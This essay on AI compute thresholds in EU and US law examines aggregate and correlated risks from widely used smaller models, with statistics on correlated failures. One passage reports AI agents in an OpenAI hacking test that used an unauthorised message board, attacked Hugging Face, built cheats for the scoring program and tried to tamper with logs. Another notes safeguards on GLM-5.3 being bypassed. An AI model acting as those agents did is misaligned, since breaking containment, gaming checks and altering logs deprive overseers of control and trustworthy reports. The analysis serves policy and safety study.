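# Aggregate and correlated risk from widely used AI models below frontier thresholds

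## Which models compute thresholds cover and which they leave out

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in law or policy, above which an AI model's developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Developers of models below the threshold have fewer duties or none. The European Union, California and New York all have compute thresholds, which rest on the assumption that serious risk is concentrated in the few models trained with the most computation.

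Smaller models can do harm in other ways. A model not considered dangerous may answer millions of questions a day, so that rare mistakes add up. Many products may share one such model and fail at the same time for the same reason. Companies can also use cheap AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to make decisions that employees used to make. How much these risks matter compared with those from the largest models is hard to judge and depends partly on what the thresholds measure.

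### Training compute and model families

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A language model is in essence a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. For the standard design there is a rule of thumb:

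training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word in the training text. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

A compute threshold is also roughly a spending threshold, because training a larger model in the same time takes more chips. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, sustains very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. A hundred of these chips would need about a month to reach 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a month would take ten thousand chips, and reaching 10^26 would take a hundred thousand.

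Most organisations that use AI avoid the cost of training a model from scratch by starting from one that someone else has trained. This is called the base model, and whatever they make from it is a derivative. They may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. They may shrink it by pruning (deleting parameters) or quantisation (storing each parameter less precisely), so that it runs on cheaper machines. They may also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, or merge two models by averaging their parameters. If the developer of the base model has published its parameters, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can do all this without asking permission or telling anybody.

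Derivative models take very little compute to make. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model above on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used for its original training. A threshold that counted only the fine-tuning compute would not cover the resulting model.

### Why regulators sort by a proxy

Regulators can examine only a few models closely. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before its enforcement powers began. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. That would leave about one official per model, or fewer, even if the unit examined no models below the threshold. The regulator needs a quick, crude form of triage to decide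 which models get an expert's time.

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI law each year. Lawmakers set criteria for those definitions, which the department lists on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Developers should be able to tell early, if possible before training starts, whether the law covers them. This should be simple to determine, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

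Training compute does well on the first two counts. A developer chooses the size of the model and the data set in advance, so it can calculate training compute before training begins, whereas it can test what a model can do only once the model exists. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pace themselves partly by another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but listed drawbacks. The article explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A count of all training compute includes that stage.

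Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If he is right, the company can easily count the compute it used but outsiders have difficulty estimating it, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's own count or on a power to inspect.

### The lines as they stand in December 2026

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is an indicative threshold from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. A model above it that can generate text, speech, images or video will normally count as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These requirements are somewhat lighter for open-weight models.

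The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, in Article 51. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is capable enough to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

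The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, according to MLex, which also reported in 2025 that the Commission planned an update and could make one itself by delegated act. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed itself by April. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, but it rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, and the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. There was no public sign of a delegated act by early December, so the threshold appears to stand, though changing it would not require a new law.

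Thresholds in the United States are ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no standard for what these documents contain, but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk.

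New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models with more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. Laws rarely cover derivative models in this way. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Large developers with models above the threshold must publish a safety plan and report safety incidents, within 72 hours according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

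### What falls below

Whether a model falls below the threshold depends on which threshold is meant. Meta's 2024 Llama models, all open-weight, show how widely training compute can vary within one family. Meta reported the compute for the largest model; the other figures are calculated with the rule of thumb and count only each model's own training run.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU, 10^23 | EU, 10^25 | California, 10^26 |
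|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | about 7 × 10^22 | below | below | below |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | about 7 × 10^23 | above | below | below |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | about 6 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | above | below |

The EU presumes that the largest of the four models poses systemic risk, while California treats it as an ordinary model. Meta made the smallest by pruning the 8-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate larger models in the same family. This smallest model exceeds the EU's lower threshold only if the compute used to train its 8-billion-parameter parent is added to its own.

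The law's rules for counting compute leave out most derivatives. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Hardly any fine-tuning comes near that. The compute thresholds therefore don't cover a hospital or a bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own records. The cheaper versions of large models that AI companies sell alongside their best ones may also fall below a threshold that the best one crosses, since a small model can get much of its ability from distillation rather than from a long training run of its own.

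Narrow systems are also left out because they are not general-purpose models. A program that ranks job applications or scores borrowers may need very little compute, but it would not count as a general-purpose model however much it used. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which stays outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which it regulates according to risk, while it regulates general-purpose models according to capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses, which are defined by a system's purpose rather than its training compute.

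Models that fall below the American thresholds are no longer necessarily weak. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to a social media clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread. A reply in the thread pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to have used more.

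In California, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models has crossed the compute threshold, but it owes transparency reports only for the models that crossed it. A model trained with, say, 8 × 10^25 operations would not require one, even if it was among the best in the world when it was released. In the EU, by contrast, so many models are passing 10^25 operations that the threshold may soon cover too many to examine closely.

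Kaplan's figure, however, concerns models under a very high compute threshold, from a company with exceptional researchers and a great deal of hardware. It does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model on a company's own server can do what Claude does, or that the small models in the table are dangerous in the way lawmakers had in mind.

### Three ways to cause harm

Lawmakers had in mind single-model catastrophic risk, in which one model causes enormous damage in one incident. For example, someone with little training might use a very capable model to plan and carry out an attack that shuts off a city's water. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

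Aggregate risk is the total expected harm from many deployments, each of which may contribute little. Suppose a cheap model writes up customer calls for call centres in many industries, and one write-up in ten thousand contains an error that costs the customer $100. At 50 million calls a day, this comes to 5,000 errors and $500,000 in losses daily. The losses pass $1 billion in less than six years without any incident that anyone would report under SB 53.

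Correlated risk is the risk that many deployments fail together because their failures are not independent. If a dozen pharmacy chains used chat assistants derived from one base model, and that model confused a new medicine with an older one of similar name, all twelve assistants would give the same wrong advice on the day the medicine went on sale. Twelve unrelated assistants might make just as many mistakes over a year, but a customer who asked at a second pharmacy would probably catch the error, whereas assistants built on the same model would repeat it.

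The aggregate loss depends on how often people use a model, and the pharmacy failure depends on how many products share one. Training compute does not measure either. California's legislature did consider models below its threshold. *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, includes a finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then call for further legislation. That finding concerns catastrophes from smaller models, so it would not cover the call-centre errors.

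## Why thresholds assume that risk lies in the largest models

The case for compute thresholds rests on four claims:

1. The more compute a developer spends on training a model, the more the model can do.
2. New dangerous abilities therefore appear first in the models that took the most compute.
3. The worst harms require those abilities.
4. Few organisations can pay for such models, so a regulator can afford to check all of them.

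If all four are true, a regulator with 36 staff should begin with the largest models, even though smaller models might still be dangerous.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, regularly enough that researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can cause more damage if they are misused or pursue unintended goals. Kaplan supports part of this chain, describing pretraining loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

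One reason to base thresholds on training compute, rather than on a more accurate measure, is that compute limits are hard to cheat. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on test scores can tune the model to do badly on that test with little effect on its other abilities. Staying under a compute limit means training less, which generally makes the model weaker. Compute thresholds also exempt small developers, because reaching them is expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

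They would use compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to the approach of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before carrying out a full risk assessment.

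They would also regulate some models and uses below the threshold. Bias in hiring, education or public services depends on how an organisation applies a model, so they want rules for those applications whatever the model's size. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with any general-purpose model, so they want rules on those problems to cover all such models. They also think liability and criminal law should not depend on compute. They write that in a complete system, "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute".

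One of their arguments would make compute a guide to aggregate risk as well. They expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so that failures matter more. In a footnote they concede that more capable models are also more accurate, and that there is no data on which effect is larger. Price also affects how widely a model is used. A company that needs summaries of customer calls has good reason to buy the cheapest model that writes them adequately, and that model may be used more than the most capable one.

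### Leading models in 2026

Events in 2026 supported the claim that dangerous abilities appear first in leading models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since testing began in 2023.

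That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to METR's findings as reposted in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days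 trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

Both cases also suggest that overseeing a few developers is practical. Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because it alone had the model. Three people could investigate the July attack in six days because the agents had run at a single company, which gave the investigators access.

However, in both cases the danger is linked more clearly to capability than to compute. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by backslashN, most of the company's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, many of them well below. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview is among them. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together, and the number of copies a company runs at once does not depend on how much compute it used for training.

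### Whether compute predicts capability

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute predicts capability well enough to be useful. The essay cites small models that easily outperformed much larger ones, such as Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) over Falcon (180 billion) and Aya 23 (8 billion) over BLOOM (176 billion). Hooker adds that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale. Hooker concludes that thresholds as governments had set them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

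The size comparisons prove less than they seem to, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. By the rule of thumb, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training 176 billion parameters on about 0.7 trillion. A small model may therefore have used more training compute than a large one. Falcon and BLOOM were also older than the models that beat them.

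Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute and combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, provides better evidence. The table gives five entries from its data. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
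| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores 20 points higher. By comparison, GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.5, are about 8 points apart. If the speculative compute figures are even roughly right, Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, and about the same as Grok 4 with about an eightieth. On these estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4, by far the weakest of these models, but not DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5.

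The table is consistent with compute still mattering. When Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI and Google already had models that scored about 154, and a developer with a given method still gets a better model by training longer. Compute seems to remain a fair guide to which models might lead at a given moment. A fixed compute threshold in a statute is a much worse guide, because the abilities that a given amount of compute produces change every year.

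Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts to each year's new models, and would combine several measures into an index instead of relying on compute alone. Heim and Koessler also expect governments to revise their thresholds, but not necessarily downward. They would consider raising a threshold if models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips bring many small developers over it. Both sides agree that compute is a rough guide to risk, and disagree mainly about whether a first filter needs to be better.

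### How an ability reaches cheaper models

Developers can get the same ability from less training compute by cleaning the training data, for example by removing duplicates, so that the model learns as much from less text. They can also improve the model's design or training method. Such improvements are known as algorithmic progress, and other developers who learn how they work can copy them.

Distillation passes on ability more directly. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in the text. A student model can also learn from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gave to every possible next token, which carry much more information per example. Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter write in a 2025 essay that DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. They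 warn that regulators typically count only the student's training run and ignore the teacher's, which largely determines what the student can learn.

The same essay describes how a small amount of extra training in reasoning can greatly improve a model. OpenAI's o1, which the essay says was probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The essay estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

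Some of o1's gain came from letting the model work longer on each question, which uses compute at run time that a count of training operations leaves out. Extra run-time compute helps most when someone can check the answer. Suppose a cheap model finds a working exploit in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and the attacker can easily tell which one worked. In practice a model often repeats the same mistake, so the gain is smaller. Software tools such as web search and a place to run code also add abilities without any more training.

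Leading developers use all of these methods too, and the essay predicts that new abilities will keep appearing in the models that took the most compute. Diffusion is therefore consistent with danger appearing first in those models. But the danger then spreads to other models, and how quickly it spreads matters a great deal to regulators.

### How long the leaders keep their lead

Open-weight models give the best available measure of that speed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes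 out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

How far open models lag depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for general ability. For hacking, AISI's July comparison found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag has stayed about the same since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag using Epoch AI's data.

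The ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April spread within a few months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits on its own. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others have confirmed that the model is dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, using about $1,000 of compute.

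Once a model's parameters are public, checking a few developers no longer controls who uses its abilities. AISI points out that anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy where nobody can monitor it, and that the developer cannot recall it. Running such a model can also be very cheap. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

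Close oversight of the leading models gives defenders time, and the months in which they had Mythos Preview and attackers had nothing like it were valuable. But the time open-weight models take to catch up is weak evidence of what small models can do, because open-weight models can be very large. A Llama model released in 2024 had 405 billion parameters, and the best open-weight models may well have taken more than 10^25 operations to train.

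### What attackers can do with small models

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) looked at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need more than 55 trillion tokens of training text to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold, so nearly all such models fall below it.

Puri first averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That score is not high, even compared with the leaderboard's best of 52%, and Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

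The second part of the study estimated how much computing hardware an attacker would need. Puri took real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, including an automated campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts around Brexit. Puri measured what it took to generate similar text, images or audio on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the unknown quantities at random to get a range of estimates for each campaign. One V100 or a high-end Apple desktop processor would be enough for much of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed even the upper estimate for every campaign.

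The simulation shows that attackers could afford the hardware, but not that the posts would persuade anyone or that the phishing emails would work. Puri says it is "not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough. For evidence that they are, the paper relies on experiments by other researchers. In one, language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised faked faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results make the threat plausible, but a successful campaign needs more than a persuasive message.

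Puri also asked whether governments could tighten their limits on compute. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems needed more compute than any of the simulated attacks, so a limit strict enough to stop the attacks would stop this work first. The comparison covers the compute for whole tasks, not just for training language models, so it applies most directly to controls on access to chips. But a training threshold low enough to catch every model under 30 billion parameters would have a similar problem, because it would cover thousands of harmless models and the regulator could no longer use it to pick out the models that need scrutiny.

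Reports of attacks rarely name the model used, so it is hard to tell how often attackers already use small models. Puri gives the example of DeepNude, an app that used a lightweight image model to make fake nude pictures. Copies of it still contribute to sexual extortion. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger of open models after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. Lambert's best guess was that much of the activity was people working behind the scenes to fix the internet's software. Defenders find flaws too, so a count of newly discovered flaws is a poor measure of harm.

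### Dangerous ability and ordinary failure

Critics of thresholds often combine two objections. One is that a model below the threshold may have a dangerous ability that regulators expect only in larger models. The other is that a model may do a great deal of harm without any such ability. Hooker makes both objections in one essay, citing small models that outperform large ones and models far below 10^25 FLOP that produce toxic text or leak private details from their training data.

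The difference matters because the remedies differ. If a regulator had a perfect and cheap test for dangerous abilities and applied it to every new model, whatever its size, it would catch a small model that could build exploits, which would resolve the first objection. The error-prone call-centre model would rightly pass, since it has no dangerous abilities, but its mistakes would still add up.

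The claim that the worst harms require advanced abilities is plausible for a single catastrophe of the kind that SB 53 describes, but the same example shows that it is much less plausible for losses that build up over years. Over that time, a mediocre model in constant use could do more damage than a far more capable one that few people can afford.

Some harms fall under both objections. The phishing and disinformation campaigns that Puri simulated need an attacker and a model that can write convincingly, though probably not a leading one. The call-centre errors need only a company that uses the model as its maker intended, so neither safeguards against misuse nor a ban on dangerous models would prevent them.

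Heim and Koessler could reply that they have already assigned such harms to other rules. That is a good answer for a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, because an inspector can find the fault by examining the tool. It works less well for the twelve pharmacy chains whose assistants share a base model. Each assistant might pass inspection with an acceptable error rate, and an inspector who examined them one at a time would have no reason to notice that all twelve would fail on the same day.

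## How small risks add up and what correlation changes

The average loss from many AI systems is the same whether they fail together or on different days, as long as each failure does the same amount of damage. But failing together makes the worst days worse. If damage on those days grows faster than the number of failures, for example because repair teams cannot keep up, the average loss rises too.

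### The average loss

Call each organisation's use of a model a deployment. If N deployments each fail with probability p in some period, and every failure costs L, then

expected loss = N × p × L

The formula holds with or without correlation because each deployment adds p × L to the average loss, whatever happens to the others. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of an AI failure on a given day, an average of 10 fail per day. If they all run the same model and only fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in a hundred and none fail on the rest, so the average is still 10 per day.

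The call-centre losses described earlier therefore don't depend on the call centres sharing a model. Fifty different models with the same error rate would cost customers the same $500,000 a day.

### The spread around the average

The correlation r measures how strongly failures go together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the firms only ever fail together. If every firm has the same failure probability p, then once one firm has failed, the chance that another given firm has also failed is p + r × (1 − p). At r = 0.1, one failure raises that chance from 1% to 10.9%.

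The variance of the number of failures is the average squared distance from the mean. Each firm contributes p × (1 − p) to it. Each pair of firms adds a further 2 × r × p × (1 − p), and N firms form N × (N − 1)/2 pairs, so in total

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the mean. For the 1,000 firms:

| Correlation r | Mean failures a day | Standard deviation | Effective number of firms |
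|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

The last column is N/[1 + (N − 1) × r], the number of independent firms whose failure rate would vary as much from day to day. At r = 0.1, the failure rate of a thousand firms varies about as much as that of ten independent firms. The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Researchers now also use it to estimate how many independent opinions a group of AI models provides. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculates that ten AI judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. It also proves that if every pair has the same positive correlation r, the effective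 number cannot exceed 1/r, however many judges or firms there are.

With very large numbers of deployments, even a tiny correlation makes the total number of failures much more variable. Suppose 10 million deployments each have a 1% chance of failure and r is only 0.001. One failure then raises the chance of another from 1% to about 1.1%, which nobody would notice by comparing two deployments. Yet the standard deviation of the total is about 31,000 failures, 100 times the 315 it would be if failures were independent.

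This can happen even if the deployments have no contact with one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and collected the answers before the models could communicate. Thirty answers from one model were worth only about 1.1 independent answers, because the model tended to make the same error each time it got the same question. The question was the common cause of those errors, and a faulty update or a newly released medicine could likewise cause the same error across the 1,000 firms.

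### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

If every failure causes the same loss, a wider spread in the number of failures doesn't change the expected total loss. The spread still matters to anyone who has to withstand the losses on the worst day, such as an insurer. But the loss from a failure often depends on how many others happen at the same time.

Suppose one repair company serves all 1,000 firms and can fix 50 a day. A firm that fails loses $10,000 if it gets its repair the same day and $100,000 if it has to wait. The table compares four patterns of failure, each averaging 10 failures a day.

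| Pattern of failures | Correlation r | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|
| Firms fail independently | 0 | $100,000 |
| All fail on one day in 1,000; about 9 fail on other days | 0.1 | $186,000 |
| About 109 fail on one day in 11; none on other days | 0.1 | $587,000 |
| All fail on one day in 100; none on other days | 1 | $955,000 |

Independent failures almost never exceed 50 in a day, so firms don't normally have to wait. When all 1,000 fail together, 950 have to wait, and the expected loss is more than nine times higher.

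The two middle patterns have the same mean, correlation and standard deviation, but one does three times as much damage as the other. If the repair company could fix 150 firms a day, the more damaging pattern would become the less damaging one, because its clusters of 109 firms would cause no delays. A single correlation figure is therefore not enough to predict the damage. Hossain and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about votes among AI judges. When a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

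*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* argues that a company has a reason to diversify the software on its computers even if it cares only about its average costs. The paper points out that insurance and portfolio management leave the expected loss unchanged, so they help only those who dislike risk. In the paper's model, which includes the resources a firm needs to repair machines after an attack, running the same software everywhere raises the expected loss.

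Customers can also lose their fallback, as with the twelve pharmacy chains whose assistants share a base model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes harms that add up from collective harms, in which an institution stops working and the damage exceeds the sum of individual losses. For example, a hospital that loses its triage software can send patients to the next hospital, but there may be nowhere to send them if every hospital in the region loses it.

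Correlation can also reduce harm. Suppose a thousand firms each fail on one day in a hundred, and one $1 million investigation covers all the failures on a given day. If the firms fail independently, an investigation is needed almost every day. If they only fail together, one is needed on one day in a hundred. A shared model may have this advantage when its developer can find a fault once and correct it for everyone. Sharing is worse overall if the added cost of simultaneous failures exceeds the savings from a common repair.

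### Small losses and a rare catastrophe

Expected loss gives a rough way to compare the catastrophes that compute thresholds target with the everyday failures of models below those thresholds. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, its expected loss is $100 million a year. If 10 million deployments of these models each cause an average loss of $50 a year, the total is $500 million a year, five times as much.

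These numbers are invented, and modest changes reverse the ranking. If the catastrophe has a 1-in-100 chance, its expected cost is $1 billion. If each deployment loses $5, everyday losses total only $50 million. If only the chance of catastrophe changes, the two totals are equal at 1 in 200.

We can't tell from experience which probability is right, because twenty years without a catastrophe would be likely in either case. The chance is about 98% if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and 82% if it is 1 in 100. The everyday loss is easier to measure, since auditors could examine a sample of deployments. But they would also need to know how much errors in the same work cost before AI took it over. If employees' mistakes cost $60 a year, a model whose mistakes cost $50 a year has reduced the harm.

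The two categories can also overlap. If a shared fault cost each of the 10 million deployments $10,000 on one day, the loss would again be $100 billion. This could happen without any model having a dangerous ability, and no individual loss would look like a catastrophe.

Expected loss also ignores whether anyone can undo the harm. A company can refund $50 to each of its customers but cannot compensate people who have died. Hacker and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate criterion for systemic risk, alongside scale, collective harm and complexity. Someone who gives irreversible harm extra weight could reasonably put the catastrophe first even when its expected loss is lower. The same reasoning applies to some small harms, though, such as a missed cancer diagnosis, which affects one patient and may be just as permanent.

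### Why single-model tests miss joint failure

A test of one model measures p but not r, because the same individual error rates can occur with very different rates of joint failure. If two assistants each answer 1% of questions wrongly, the share that both get wrong could be anything from zero to 1%. If their errors are independent, it is 1 in 10,000.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) separates the two quantities in a simple model of errors. Each AI model gets a hidden score on each question:

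score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is common to all the models and could stand for how misleading the question is, while ξ is specific to one model. A model makes an error when its score crosses a threshold. The threshold determines the model's error rate, and ρ, the correlation between hidden scores, determines how often models err together. A developer could halve the error rate by moving the threshold, without changing ρ.

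Improving each system on its own can make the group more dangerous. Suppose the 1,000 firms replace their independent systems, which fail on 1% of days, with one shared model that fails on 0.5% of days. Each firm now has half as many failures, but they happen at every firm at once. With the repair company from the earlier example, the expected loss rises from $100,000 a day to about $478,000. The change would reduce the expected loss only if the shared model failed on fewer than about 0.1% of days. According to research described in Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011), bank regulators face the same dilemma, because making individual banks safer can make the financial system more dangerous.

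Testing systems together need not be expensive. An evaluator could give the two assistants the same 10,000 questions and list the ones each gets wrong. Each list would have about 100 questions. About one question would appear on both lists if the errors were independent, 11 if r were 0.1, and 100 if the assistants always failed on the same questions. Ordinary tests often produce the necessary data, but reports that give only each model's average score omit it.

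Another method compares how much the number of failures varies with how much it would vary if the failures were independent. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies it to the answers of five models that sorted software packages. The number of models that flagged a package varied about three times as much as independence would imply, so the paper counts the five as roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. However, models also agree when they are all correct, so a regulator interested in joint failure would have to count errors instead.

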